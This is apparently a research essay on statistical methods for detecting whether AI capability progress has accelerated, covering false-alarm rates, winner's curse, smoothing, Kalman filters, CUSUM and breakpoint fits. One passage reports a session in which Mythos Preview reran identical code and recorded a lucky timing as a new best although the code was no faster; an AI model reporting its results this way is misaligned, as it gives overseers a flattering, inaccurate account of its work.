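Over 134 days, the company's true gain is 6.0 points. For its pace to appear to have at least doubled, the measured gain must be at least 12.0 points, which requires an upward error of at least 6.0. The standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the required error is at least 1.93 standard errors, which happens about 3% of the time. Over 61 days, the true gain is only 2.7 points, so an upward error of 2.7 points, or 0.88 standard errors, is enough to make the pace appear doubled. An error at least that large happens about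 19% of the time.

The error may well be larger than 2.2 points, because Anthropic's intervals come from refits that share most of their benchmarks, so the table also shows the result for twice that error.

| Gap between models | False doubling, error of 2.2 points | False doubling, error of 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 134 days | 3% | 17% |
| 61 days | 19% | 33% |

These rates are per comparison. A company that compared each new model with the last every 61 days would make six comparisons a year and see about one false doubling a year, even at the smaller error. If it compared them every 134 days, it would see one about every 14 years at the smaller error and about every two years at the larger. The proposal's three-month minimum therefore prevents many false alarms.

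The same method can test the Mythos Preview result. With an error of 2.2 points, a company on trend would have about a 0.07% chance of showing a ratio of 2.66 or more over 134 days, and about a 2.2% chance of showing 3.29 or more over 61 days. The larger ratio is therefore weaker evidence of a change. With an error of 4.4 points, the chances rise to 5% and 16%, and even the 134-day result can't be clearly distinguished from noise.

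### What a high threshold misses

A threshold at five times the baseline almost never fires on noise. For a company on trend to reach it over 134 days, error would have to add 24 points to the company's gain. The chance of that is negligible with an error of 2.2 points and about 1 in 18,000 with an error of 4.4. But a high threshold also fails to fire on large real accelerations. The next table gives the chance that each trigger fires over 134 days, with the result for the larger error in brackets.

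| True pace, relative to baseline | Trigger at two times | Trigger at five times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% (17%) | Almost 0 (under 0.01%) |
| 2 | 50% (50%) | Almost 0 (0.2%) |
| 3 | 97% (83%) | Under 0.01% (3%) |
| 4 | Over 99.9% (97%) | 3% (17%) |
| 5 | Over 99.9% (99.8%) | 50% (50%) |

If a company tripled its pace, the five-times trigger would almost certainly not fire. More precise scores would not fix this, because a tripling is below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe their threshold as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept, so they could reply that it is meant to be conservative. That reply is fair as long as more sensitive rules exist alongside the threshold.

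The equivalence between three months at five times the speed and a year at double speed is a weaker defence. A company that stays at double speed has a ratio of two in every window, so it never crosses the threshold however much extra progress it accumulates. A trigger based on the extra progress itself, such as one that fires when a company is about 16 points (a year of baseline progress) ahead of trend, would treat the two cases alike.

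The test can also miss the acceleration it is meant to detect, because it measures average speed between two releases, and releases rarely coincide with the moment the pace starts to rise. Suppose a company's pace rises to five times the baseline for the last 90 days before a release, and the nearest eligible predecessor is 134 days old. The first 44 days at normal pace pull the average down to 3.7 times the baseline.

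### An uncertain baseline

The baseline in these ratios is also an estimate. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a line to a company's scores, but their Mythos Preview calculation uses only two models. With an error of 2.2 points per score, a baseline from two models 357 days apart has a standard error of 3.2 points a year, or 19% of its value.

For small independent errors, the relative variance of a ratio is roughly the sum of two relative variances:

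(SE of ratio / ratio)² ≈ (SE of rₙ / rₙ)² + (SE of r₀ / r₀)²

A baseline that is too low raises the ratio more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. A ratio of 2.66 becomes 3.3 if the baseline is 3.2 points too low, and 2.2 if it is 3.2 points too high. Fieller's method, a standard way to compute an interval for a ratio, accounts for this asymmetry.

| Measured ratio | 95% interval, baseline treated as exact | 95% interval, baseline uncertain |
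|---|---|---|
| 2.66 (134 days) | 1.6 to 3.7 | 1.5 to 4.7 |
| 3.29 (61 days) | 1.1 to 5.5 | 1.0 to 6.7 |

Both intervals include a doubling, and the 61-day interval extends from no acceleration to well past the proposed threshold. For the company on trend, uncertainty about the baseline also raises the false-alarm rate over 134 days from 3% to 6%. Over 61 days it adds only about one percentage point, because most of the error comes from the recent rate.

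Collecting data on more new models does not remove this error. If the fixed baseline is 3.2 points too low, every later ratio comes out 24% too high. A longer baseline period reduces the error. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models across the industry improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they refitted the scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks, 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. An uncertainty of about 20% either way is good for this field, but it still means a ratio of 2.66 could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.3.

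The choice of period can affect the estimated slope more than the error within that period. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the slope was 0.352 before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. Five times the later slope is almost ten times the earlier one. A company and a regulator could agree on the multiple and use the same scores, yet reach opposite conclusions because one starts the baseline in 2018 and the other in 2024.

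### Counting only the record-setters

A rule that counts only frontier models selects them by measured score, so it favours models whose errors happened to raise their scores. For the company on trend, with 61 days between models, error alone makes the new model score below the previous one 19% of the time, and the rule drops those models. The remaining models have an average measured pace of 22.6 points a year, although the true pace is 16.4, and 23% of them appear to have doubled the true pace. With 134 days between models, the selection raises the average pace by only 3%, because few models fail to set a record. These figures assume that the previous model's score was not inflated in the same way. If it was, the next gain is smaller and the two biases partly cancel.

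Small score differences can decide which models are included in a trend. Opus 5's 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 on the AECI is well within the error, but it would make Opus 5 a frontier model under the five-times proposal's definition. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and leaves it out of the trend.

Statisticians call the inflation of winning scores the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measured it on public leaderboards in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew a random sample from the 500 tasks, ranked 173 models on it, and calculated how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling the average excess to the full test, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated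 inflation.

Xu and colleagues checked their correction by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, averaged across benchmarks. Keeping a test private does not remove the bias in the winner's score, because sampling error causes it even when no model has been tuned to the test. A larger test reduces the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

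If every record were inflated by the same 0.9 points, the difference between two records would not change. Inflation raises the measured pace only when it grows, which can happen when more models compete with nearly equal scores, as Xu and colleagues describe on current leaderboards.

Companies can introduce the same bias when they choose among versions of one model. Anthropic represents each model in its trend by the configuration with the highest AECI across thinking and effort settings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) derives a formula for how much picking the best of N candidates inflates the score, which for equally good candidates gives σ × √(2 ln N), or 1.79σ for five. This approximation is too high for small N. The exact average for five independent candidates is 1.16σ, and the inflation is lower still for settings of the same model because they share much of their random error.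 But if newer models have more settings to choose from, the bias grows over the series and makes progress look faster.

Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview, after optimising a piece of code, ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code. The model noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a lucky run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, even though the code had not become any faster.

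### Regression to the mean after a jump

An unusually large gain is likely to contain some luck, and the next gain is then likely to look unusually small. Suppose the company on trend really gains 6 points over 134 days, but error adds another 6, so its pace appears to have doubled. If both scores have the same error variance, then on average the newer score is 3 points too high and the older one is 3 points too low. The next comparison starts from the newer score, so another real gain of 6 over the following 134 days will on average appear as a gain of only 3, half the trend.

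This makes responses to false alarms look successful. If the company had tightened its safeguards or slowed its research after the apparent doubling, the drop would seem to prove that the response had worked. To judge the response, the company would need to know how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

An analyst can allow for luck in advance by pulling the measured rate towards the baseline:

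adjusted rate = r₀ + w × (rₙ − r₀), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the measured rate and τ is the typical size of real changes in pace. Nobody knows τ for AI progress. If, for illustration, τ is half the baseline, or 8.2 points a year, and the error stays at 2.2 points per score, the ratio of 2.66 over 134 days shrinks to 1.8 and the ratio of 3.29 over 61 days shrinks to 1.4. A larger τ would shrink both ratios less, and someone who expects AI to transform the pace of research would have reason to choose one.

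The models after Mythos Preview give mixed evidence. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were both on the earlier trend, which is what regression to the mean would produce. But they belong to a different class of model from Mythos Preview, so a return to trend was likely even if the jump was real. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 later scored above the old trend line. Luck in Mythos Preview's score can't explain that, but a set of benchmarks that suits all three models could. A single real jump followed by progress at the old pace would also put later models above the line. Telling that apart from a lasting acceleration requires enough additional models to measure the slope after the jump.

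## Smoothing a series, and the delay it costs

Smoothing, or filtering, combines a score with earlier ones to reduce the effect of luck. Including older scores makes the estimate steadier but more out of date, so the analyst has to decide how much delay to accept.

In a hypothetical example of the trade-off, a developer runs its agent 1,000 times a month and counts the unauthorised actions. The true rate is 5 per 1,000 runs for six months, then rises by 1 a month until it reaches 10 in month 11, and stays there. The developer investigates when the metric reaches 8, and the true rate reaches that level in month 9. If the actions occur independently, the variance of the count equals its average, so at a true rate of 5 the standard deviation is about 2.2.

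### Moving averages

A moving average replaces each score with the mean of the latest n scores:

average = (sum of the latest n scores) / n

If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the average of the last n scores has variance σ²/n. Those scores are on average (n − 1)/2 periods old, so the smoothed series lags a steady rise by that many periods. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gives the lag as (n + 1)/2 because he measures it from the next period, the one he is forecasting.

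| Month | True rate | Count per 1,000 runs | Three-month average | Six-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | | |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | | |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 4.3 | |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 | |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 11 | 10 | 7 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 10 | 13 | 10.7 | 8.5 |
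| 13 | 10 | 11 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

The raw count reaches 8 in month 5 by luck, before anything has changed. It reaches 8 again in month 8 but falls to 5 in month 9, when an investigation would be justified. The three-month average prompts action in month 10 and the six-month average in month 12, as expected from their lags of 1 and 2.5 months.

In return for the delay, smoothing gives the developer fewer false alarms. If the true rate stayed at 5, the raw count would still be 8 or more in 13% of months. The three-month average would be that high in 2% of months, and the six-month average in 0.15%.

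A steadier series also lets the developer set a lower line. With the line at 7 instead of 8, the six-month average gives a false alarm in about 2% of months, the same rate as the three-month average with the line at 8. Both averages then prompt action in month 10, though without noise the six-month average would do so in month 11. So part of the delay from heavier smoothing comes from not lowering the line, and formal alarm rules set the line and the amount of smoothing together.

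A moving average can also move in the wrong direction when an unusual score leaves the window. In month 11 the true rate rose, but the six-month average fell from 7.3 to 7.0 because a 7 replaced the unlucky 9 from month 5. Nau's remedy is to give the newest and oldest scores half weight. An analyst studying the past can avoid the lag by centring the window, so that each average also uses later scores. The statistics program JMP offers this option, but it doesn't help with a decision about the newest score.

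### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing moves the old estimate part of the way towards each new score:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (new score − old estimate)

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The newest score gets weight a, the one before it a(1 − a), the next a(1 − a)², and so on, so old scores lose weight gradually instead of dropping out. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the smoothed score's variance for independent errors, which approaches σ² × a/(2 − a) as the series gets longer. The mean lag is (1 − a)/a periods.

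When the weight a is 1/2, the variance is a third of the original and the lag is one month, exactly as for the three-month average. Setting a to 2/(n + 1) gives the same variance and lag as an n-period average. In the example, starting from an estimate of 5, weights of 1/2 and 2/7 lead to action in months 10 and 12, the same months as the three-month and six-month averages.

Successive smoothed values share most of their data, so they are highly correlated. If the smoothed rate is above the line three months in a row, the developer doesn't have three independent pieces of evidence.

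Even a long series may not show which weight is best. Nau compared several weights on 99 observations by how well each forecast the next one. Using the latest observation alone gave a typical error of 122. The best weight, 0.3, gave 98, but weights of 0.2 and 0.5 gave 100 and 101. He treats weights from 0.2 to 0.5 as about equally good and chooses among them by how much steadiness or responsiveness the user needs. For a safety metric, that depends on how bad a late response would be compared with a false alarm.

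### Rolling slopes

A rate trigger needs an estimate of the pace as well as the level. A rolling regression fits a straight line to the latest n scores and refits it each period:

slope = Σ (period − middle period) × score / Σ (period − middle period)²

With one score per period, the variance of a fitted line's slope is 12σ² / (n(n² − 1)). With a true rate of 5, the standard error of the slope is 1.6 a month over three months and 0.53 over six. The real rise in the example is 1 a month, which is smaller than the three-month standard error, so a three-month slope is nearly useless. When the pace is changing steadily, the slope also lags by (n − 1)/2 periods, because it describes the pace at the middle of the window.

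The six-month slope does better but is still erratic. It is 0.8 in month 8, about zero in month 9 and 0.6 in month 10. It first exceeds 1 in month 12, a month after the rise ended. A twelve-month window would cut the standard error to 0.19, but it would mix the five-month rise with at least six months of no change.

The end of the fitted line also estimates the current level, without lagging behind a steady rise. But removing the lag brings back much of the noise. The estimate's variance is σ² × (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)), or 0.52σ² for six months, about three times that of the six-month average.

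Smoothing a series before estimating its pace reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) simulated AI progress, smoothed the series by fitting curves to a moving window, and looked for periods when acceleration was increasing. From low to high noise, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 15% and the detection rate fell from 95% to 85%. Orban acknowledges that real series suitable for such a test aren't yet available.

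### The Kalman filter

In the methods so far, the analyst chooses the weights directly. The Kalman filter calculates them from assumptions about how the series behaves. TensorFlow's *tfp.sts.LocalLinearTrend*, a page of documentation for a software library, sets out the version with a level and a trend:

level = last level + last slope + level noise

slope = last slope + slope noise

score = level + measurement noise

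For each new score, the filter computes a forecast, the last level plus the last slope, and compares it with the score:

surprise = score − forecast

new level = forecast + K₁ × surprise

new slope = last slope + K₂ × surprise

K₁ is the forecast's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the measurement variance. If the forecast and the score are equally uncertain, K₁ is one half and the new level is midway between the forecast and the score. K₂ is larger when the analyst assumes the slope changes a lot.

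The two noise settings are measurement noise, the error in a single score, and process noise, the amount the underlying quantity moves between scores. This version sets process noise separately for the level and the slope. When a score differs from the filter's prediction, the filter treats the difference mostly as real change if process noise is high relative to measurement noise, and mostly as measurement error if it is low.

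In the safety example the measurement variance is about 5. Let the level vary by a further 1 each month, also as a variance, and the slope by 0.1. The weights then settle at K₁ = 0.5 and K₂ = 0.1. For any settled weights, measurement noise gives the level a variance of

σ² × (2K₁² + K₂(2 − 3K₁)) / (K₁(4 − 2K₁ − K₂))

which here is 0.38σ². The level has no lag behind a steady rise once the slope has caught up. The slope itself lags by K₁/K₂ − ½ periods while the pace is changing steadily, which here is 4.5 months.

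Starting from a level of 5 and no trend, this filter prompts action in month 10, no earlier than the three-month average does. By month 13 its level is 11.4 and its forecast for month 14 is 12.1, although the true rate had levelled off at 10 two months earlier. The count in month 14 was 6. Tracking a trend removes the lag while the rate is rising, but makes the estimate overshoot when the rise ends.

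The filter is more useful for model releases, which come at irregular intervals and have scores of unequal quality. It gives more weight to a score that follows a long gap, because the forecast's variance grows with the time since the last score, and less weight to a noisy score. With a forecast error of 3 points, a capability score with an error of 2.2 points would move the estimate 65% of the way to the score, and one with an error of 4.4 points would move it 32%.

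### Why a few releases cannot determine the noise settings

Analysts usually estimate the noise settings from the series itself, by separating measurement noise from process noise. Measurement noise tends to reverse, because an unluckily high score is usually followed by a lower one, while process noise persists. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2016) show that, in a model with a level but no trend, the variance of the change between successive scores equals the process variance plus twice the measurement variance. The covariance between neighbouring changes is minus the measurement variance. Six releases a year give only five changes and four pairs of neighbouring changes, so a single odd score can dominate both estimates.

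The settings matter a great deal. For the filter without a trend, the weight K settles where

K² / (1 − K) = process variance / measurement variance

If the process variance is a tenth of the measurement variance, K is 0.27. If it is ten times the measurement variance, K is 0.92. A score 5 points above the forecast would raise the estimated level by 1.4 points in the first case and 4.6 in the second, and a handful of scores could be consistent with both ratios.

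Estimating the settings can fail on much longer series too. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, simulated series of 100 observations and fitted a simple model of this kind to each. In 29.6% of the simulations, the typical error in the underlying quantity was at least 50% larger with the estimated settings than with the true ones. The estimates were worst when measurement noise was much larger than process noise, which is when smoothing is most needed. The estimated measurement noise was often close to zero, so the filter followed the raw data. The problem persisted even with 500 observations. It was milder in a model closer to the ones used here, in which the level does not tend to return to an average.

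The same thing happened with real data on 15 polar bears, where the filter had to separate the bears' movement from the drift of the sea ice. For three bears, the estimated error in the ice data was almost zero, although they had used much the same ice as the others. Those three also had some of the highest estimates of distance travelled, but nothing would have looked wrong if only one of them had been tracked.

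Supplying the measurement noise from outside the series helps. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed it at its true value, the share of simulations with the large errors fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. AI developers are well placed to do this because they can estimate a score's error from individual test items and repeated runs. If they leave out a source of error, such as the choice of benchmarks, their noise estimate will be too low and the filter will follow noise.

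A filter's own error bars don't include the uncertainty in its estimated settings. *State space time series modelling of the Dutch Labour Force Survey* calls them "naive" because they are calculated as if those settings were true. One correction is to simulate many series, re-estimate the settings on each, and run the filter on the real data with each set of estimates. With few model releases, I would trust the result only if it held across a wide range of plausible settings.

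### What smoothing assumes

All the variance formulas assume independent errors. If errors are correlated across months, each additional month adds less information, just as additional test questions from the same source do. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two months, a six-month average still has 42% of the original variance, compared with 17% if the errors were independent.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Forecasting Theory* notes that moving averages and exponential smoothing are both based on a model in which the underlying value is constant. A new agent release can change that value abruptly. If the true rate jumped from 5 to 10, the three-month average would typically reach 8 in the second month at the new rate and the six-month average in the fourth. A developer that knows the release date can restart the average then, but the estimate will be noisier for the first few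 months.

The errors must also have no consistent direction. Suppose the grader in the safety example had always counted two harmless file reads per 1,000 runs as violations, making every count 2 higher. If the starting values came from the same grader, every smoothed value would also be 2 higher, because the weights in each filter for the level add up to 1.

| Method | Month 6, no bias | Month 6, bias of 2 | First reaches 8, no bias | First reaches 8, bias of 2 |
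|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 4.0 | 6.0 | Month 5 | Month 2 |
| Three-month average | 6.0 | 8.0 | Month 10 | Month 6 |
| Six-month average | 5.2 | 7.2 | Month 12 | Month 9 |
| Exponential smoothing, a = 0.5 | 5.4 | 7.4 | Month 10 | Month 5 |
| Kalman filter with trend | 5.5 | 7.5 | Month 10 | Month 5 |

The six-month average now prompts action in month 9, the right month, but only because the bias happens to offset the lag.

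A constant bias cancels out of a rolling slope, as it does from the difference between two scores, but a bias that starts partway through the series does not. If the developer switched to this grader while the true rate stayed at 5, the six-month slope would climb to about 0.5 a month and wouldn't return to zero until every score in the window came from the new grader. A bias that keeps growing produces a false slope for as long as it grows. Gaming also pushes scores in one direction, so smoothing doesn't remove it either.

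### Reducing error at the source

A developer can also make each score more accurate before it enters the series. The six-month average in the example draws on 6,000 runs, but most of them are from earlier months, when the true rate was lower. If the developer ran the agent 6,000 times every month, each monthly figure would be as precise as that average and would have no lag, because all its runs would be from the current month. With the line at 8, the monthly figures would have about a 60% chance of prompting action by month 9 and more than a 90% chance by month 10. This approach would require six times as much testing.

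The extra runs need to cover new scenarios. Miller's split of the variance implies that repeating the old ones reduces only the part that comes from randomness in the agent's behaviour. For tests in which a model answers with a single token (a word or part of one), Miller suggests using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, which takes less compute than repetition. This removes the randomness in the answers, which in his example cuts the variance by two thirds. The method doesn't work for agents or for models that reason before they answer.

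Averaging benchmark scores across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, can also help. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested this on 30 tasks. Averaging improved predictions of which larger model would do better, by 2.4% on average, and made forecasts of a larger model's score more accurate on 20 of the tasks. The checkpoints already exist when training ends, so this doesn't require waiting for another release. However, the average describes a slightly less trained model than the final one, and averaging reduces only the variation between checkpoints.

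Testing old and new models on the same items adds no lag either, and neither does rerunning older models on a new harness or with a new grader. Rerunning also removes the shift caused by the new harness or grader, which no filter can detect as an error. In the grader example, regrading the earlier months' transcripts would immediately remove the false slope.

| Method | What it reduces | Delay | Main cost |
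|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing over time | Independent noise | Grows with the amount of smoothing | Late response |
| More items | Luck in the choice of items, and randomness in answers | None | Writing and running more tests |
| Repeated runs | Randomness in answers | None | Computing power |
| Same items for both models | Shared luck in the difference | None | Keeping items usable for years |
| Older models rerun on the new harness | Systematic shift between old and new scores | None | Keeping old models available |

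How long all this testing takes doesn't depend on when the next model comes out. For a company whose comparable releases are 134 days apart, averaging three of them adds a lag of 134 days.

Better measurement also makes filters easier to use. Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite work on animal populations which found that repeating counts within each survey makes it much easier to separate measurement noise from real change, and can help more than extending the series. A laboratory can repeat its tests within a week, but it would need years to extend a series of frontier models.

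## Testing whether a trend has changed

A developer who has smoothed a series still has to decide how large a rise counts as a real change. Two numbers describe any such rule. The false-alarm rate is how often the rule signals a change when none has occurred, and statisticians usually quote it as the average number of observations between false alarms. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm.

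With the same data, reducing false alarms increases the delay in detecting a real change, and vice versa. For example, a rule might fire when a single score is more than two standard deviations above or below its expected value. If errors follow a bell curve, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 22 scores. After the true average shifts by one standard deviation, the rule takes about six scores to fire. With the limit at three standard deviations, false alarms fall to one in 370 scores, but the delay grows to 44 scores. A better rule can improve this trade-off but can't remove it, because setting the limit high enough to prevent most false alarms also delays the detection of small real changes.

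### The cumulative-sum rule

The rule above ignores every score but the latest. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive scores. The analyst first subtracts the expected value from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives z. Each new z then updates a running sum that can't fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

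The rule fires when the sum exceeds a limit, h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

The two settings are k and h. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect. Subtracting k pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed, but the sum climbs after a shift larger than k. The limit h determines how much evidence the analyst requires.

In the safety example from the previous section, the expected count is 5 unauthorised actions a month and the standard deviation is about 2.2. If k is half a standard deviation (1.1), each month adds the count minus 6.1 to the sum. If h is five standard deviations, the limit is 11.2. The sum is zero in month 4.

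| Month | Count | Count minus 6.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 4 | −2.1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 5 | −1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| 11 | 7 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 13 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

The rule fires in month 12, although the true rate began to rise in month 7. With h at three standard deviations (6.7), it would have fired in month 10. The last month at zero also gives an estimate of when the change began. Here that estimate is month 5, two months too early, because the count that month was high by chance.

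The next table shows the effect of each value of h, assuming that k is half a standard deviation, sums are kept in both directions, and errors are normally distributed. The figures for h = 4 and h = 5 are standard textbook values, and those for the other two values come from a common approximation.

| Limit h | Observations between false alarms | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
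|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 168 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1,290 | 12.3 |

Each step up in h adds about two observations to the detection delay and nearly triples the average time between false alarms. At h = 5, the rule gives fewer false alarms than the single-score rule with its limit at three standard deviations, and detects the shift in about 10 observations instead of 44. A developer who only cares about rises can drop the lower sum, which roughly doubles the time between false alarms. False alarms come at random, and 465 observations is only the average time between them, so there is roughly a 10% chance of one within the first 50 observations.

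What these numbers mean in practice depends on how often observations arrive. With h at 5:

| One observation every | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 134 days (model releases) | 171 years | 3.8 years |
| 61 days (model releases) | 78 years | 1.7 years |
| Month | 39 years | 10 months |
| Day | 15 months | 10 days |

The standard settings suit daily monitoring of a deployed agent, as long as errors on different days are independent. They are a poor fit for model releases, where they give 78 years between false alarms, far longer than necessary. If h is 3 and a model is released every 61 days, a false alarm occurs about once a decade and detection takes about 13 months.

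A change of pace is easier to detect than a one-time shift. Capability scores rise even at a steady pace, so the analyst applies the rule to deviations from the old trend line. If the pace doubles, these deviations grow with every release. The hypothetical company from earlier has a true pace of 16.36 points a year, an error of 2.2 points per score and a release every 61 days. After a doubling, its next three scores lie on average 1.2, 2.5 and 3.7 standard deviations above the old line, which is enough to push the sum past 5 at the third release, six months after the change. With an error of 4.4 points, detection takes five releases.

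This assumes that the analyst knows the old line exactly. If the baseline slope is 3.2 points a year too low (the standard error of a two-model baseline in the earlier example), deviations from the baseline grow even when the trend hasn't changed. That error alone would trigger the rule at the eighth release, after 16 months. Re-estimating the baseline with each new release would avoid the false alarm, but the baseline would also adjust to a real acceleration, making it harder to detect.

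### Fitting a line in two pieces

CUSUM reports that something has changed. To estimate how much faster progress has become, analysts often fit a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the date τ and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. Anthropic has applied a fit of this kind to its own index. If the analyst has a reason to fix τ in advance, for example at the day staff first received a new research model, ordinary regression estimates c and its standard error. By the usual test, the bend is significant if c is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

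Usually nobody knows τ, so the software tries every possible date and keeps the one that fits best. This makes the bend look more significant than it is, because each extra date is another chance for noise to produce a large bend. If 20 dates gave independent tests at the 5% level, 64% of series with no change would show a significant bend on at least one date. Tests at neighbouring dates use nearly the same data, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still large. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated that the cut-off should be about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96 when searching the middle 70% of a long series for a jump in its average. The cut-off for a bend in a line is different, but also above 1.96. With a short series, the safest method is to simulate many series that have no bend, run the whole search on each, and count how often the best bend is at least as large as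 the observed one.

The search can also place the bend near the end of the series, where two or three models determine the new slope. In the earlier example, a slope estimated from three models over four months had a standard error of 9.3 points a year, more than half the baseline rate. Analysts often prevent this by requiring a minimum number of models after the bend, which delays detection.

### How well detectors work on simulated progress

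Ho and colleagues tested a two-piece fit on simulated data in which they knew whether an acceleration had occurred. They generated models whose capability rose at a steady rate until a chosen date and faster afterwards, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. In their example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They added noise, converted the capabilities into benchmark scores, and estimated the capabilities back from those scores as the ECI does. They then fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

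At the baseline noise level, the method detected a doubling within two to three months when every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect, increasing detection time fourfold. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate of progress has doubled. Even if the method always detected a real doubling, an alarm would raise that chance only to 23% at the average false-positive rate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

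The false positives also cast doubt on the speed of detection. Surprisingly, the method found an eightfold acceleration about as quickly as a twofold one, possibly because some of the quick detections were alarms it would have raised anyway. In addition, the published formula adds noise to capabilities only before the acceleration. That may be a misprint, but if the simulation worked that way, detection was easier than it should have been.

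The figure of two to three months is also for the whole industry. At 60 models a year, the industry releases about a dozen in that time, whereas a company that releases one every 61 days has one or two.

The April 2024 bend in the real data has a slope ratio of 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of two. Given the noise, a ratio of 2.05 would be barely stronger evidence of a change, but it would have counted as a detection.

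Orban simulated a detector for "jolts", periods when the third derivative of capability is positive, meaning that acceleration is increasing. The detector smooths the series, estimates the derivatives, and combines checks on the relative size of the peak, the shape of the pattern and how long it lasts.

The two studies used different data and looked for different things, so the lower false-positive rates given earlier (5% to 15%, compared with 38%) don't show which detector is better. At each of the three noise levels Orban tried, the share of missed jolts equals the share of false positives, as would happen if he had tuned the detector to balance the two errors.

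A third derivative is also much harder to estimate than a slope. Without smoothing, estimating it takes four scores, and its standard error is 4.5σ/Δt³, compared with 1.41σ/Δt for a slope from two scores. Halving the time between scores multiplies the third derivative's standard error by eight and the slope's by two.

A more basic problem with Orban's definition is that he treats a positive third derivative as a sign of growth faster than exponential, but ordinary exponential growth, e^(kt), has a third derivative of k³e^(kt), which is always positive. Taking logarithms first would solve this, because exponential growth then becomes a straight line.

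Simulations can show how a detector performs when its assumptions hold, and a detector that fails even then isn't worth using on real scores. But they can't establish a detector's false-alarm rate on real data, where graders change, errors are correlated and progress may never have followed a straight line. For example, Ho and colleagues used bell-shaped noise in their simulations, but three of four tests on their real data rejected that assumption. Neither study simulated a developer tuning its models to the benchmarks, and no simulation can show whether AI progress has accelerated.

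### How the start date changes the answer

METR's time horizons show how much a measured pace can depend on the period chosen. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170, with doubling times measured from three start dates. The last column gives the yearly growth implied by the new doubling times.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
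|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 2019 figure for the new tasks includes old estimates for three early models.

The pace since 2024 is 2.2 times the pace since 2019 but 1.5 times the pace since 2023. If a company's trigger is a doubling of the pace, only the first comparison would meet it. Both baselines also include the models released since 2024, so the acceleration looks smaller than it would against earlier models alone. Choosing 2024 because the points seem to bend there is an informal version of the breakpoint search, and it also tends to exaggerate the change.

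The measured trend also depends on the tasks. Changing them shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, mainly because the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. These figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the recent horizons.

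Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than they affect the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out of the growth rate. The analysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for its harder tasks, a bias that would not cancel out.

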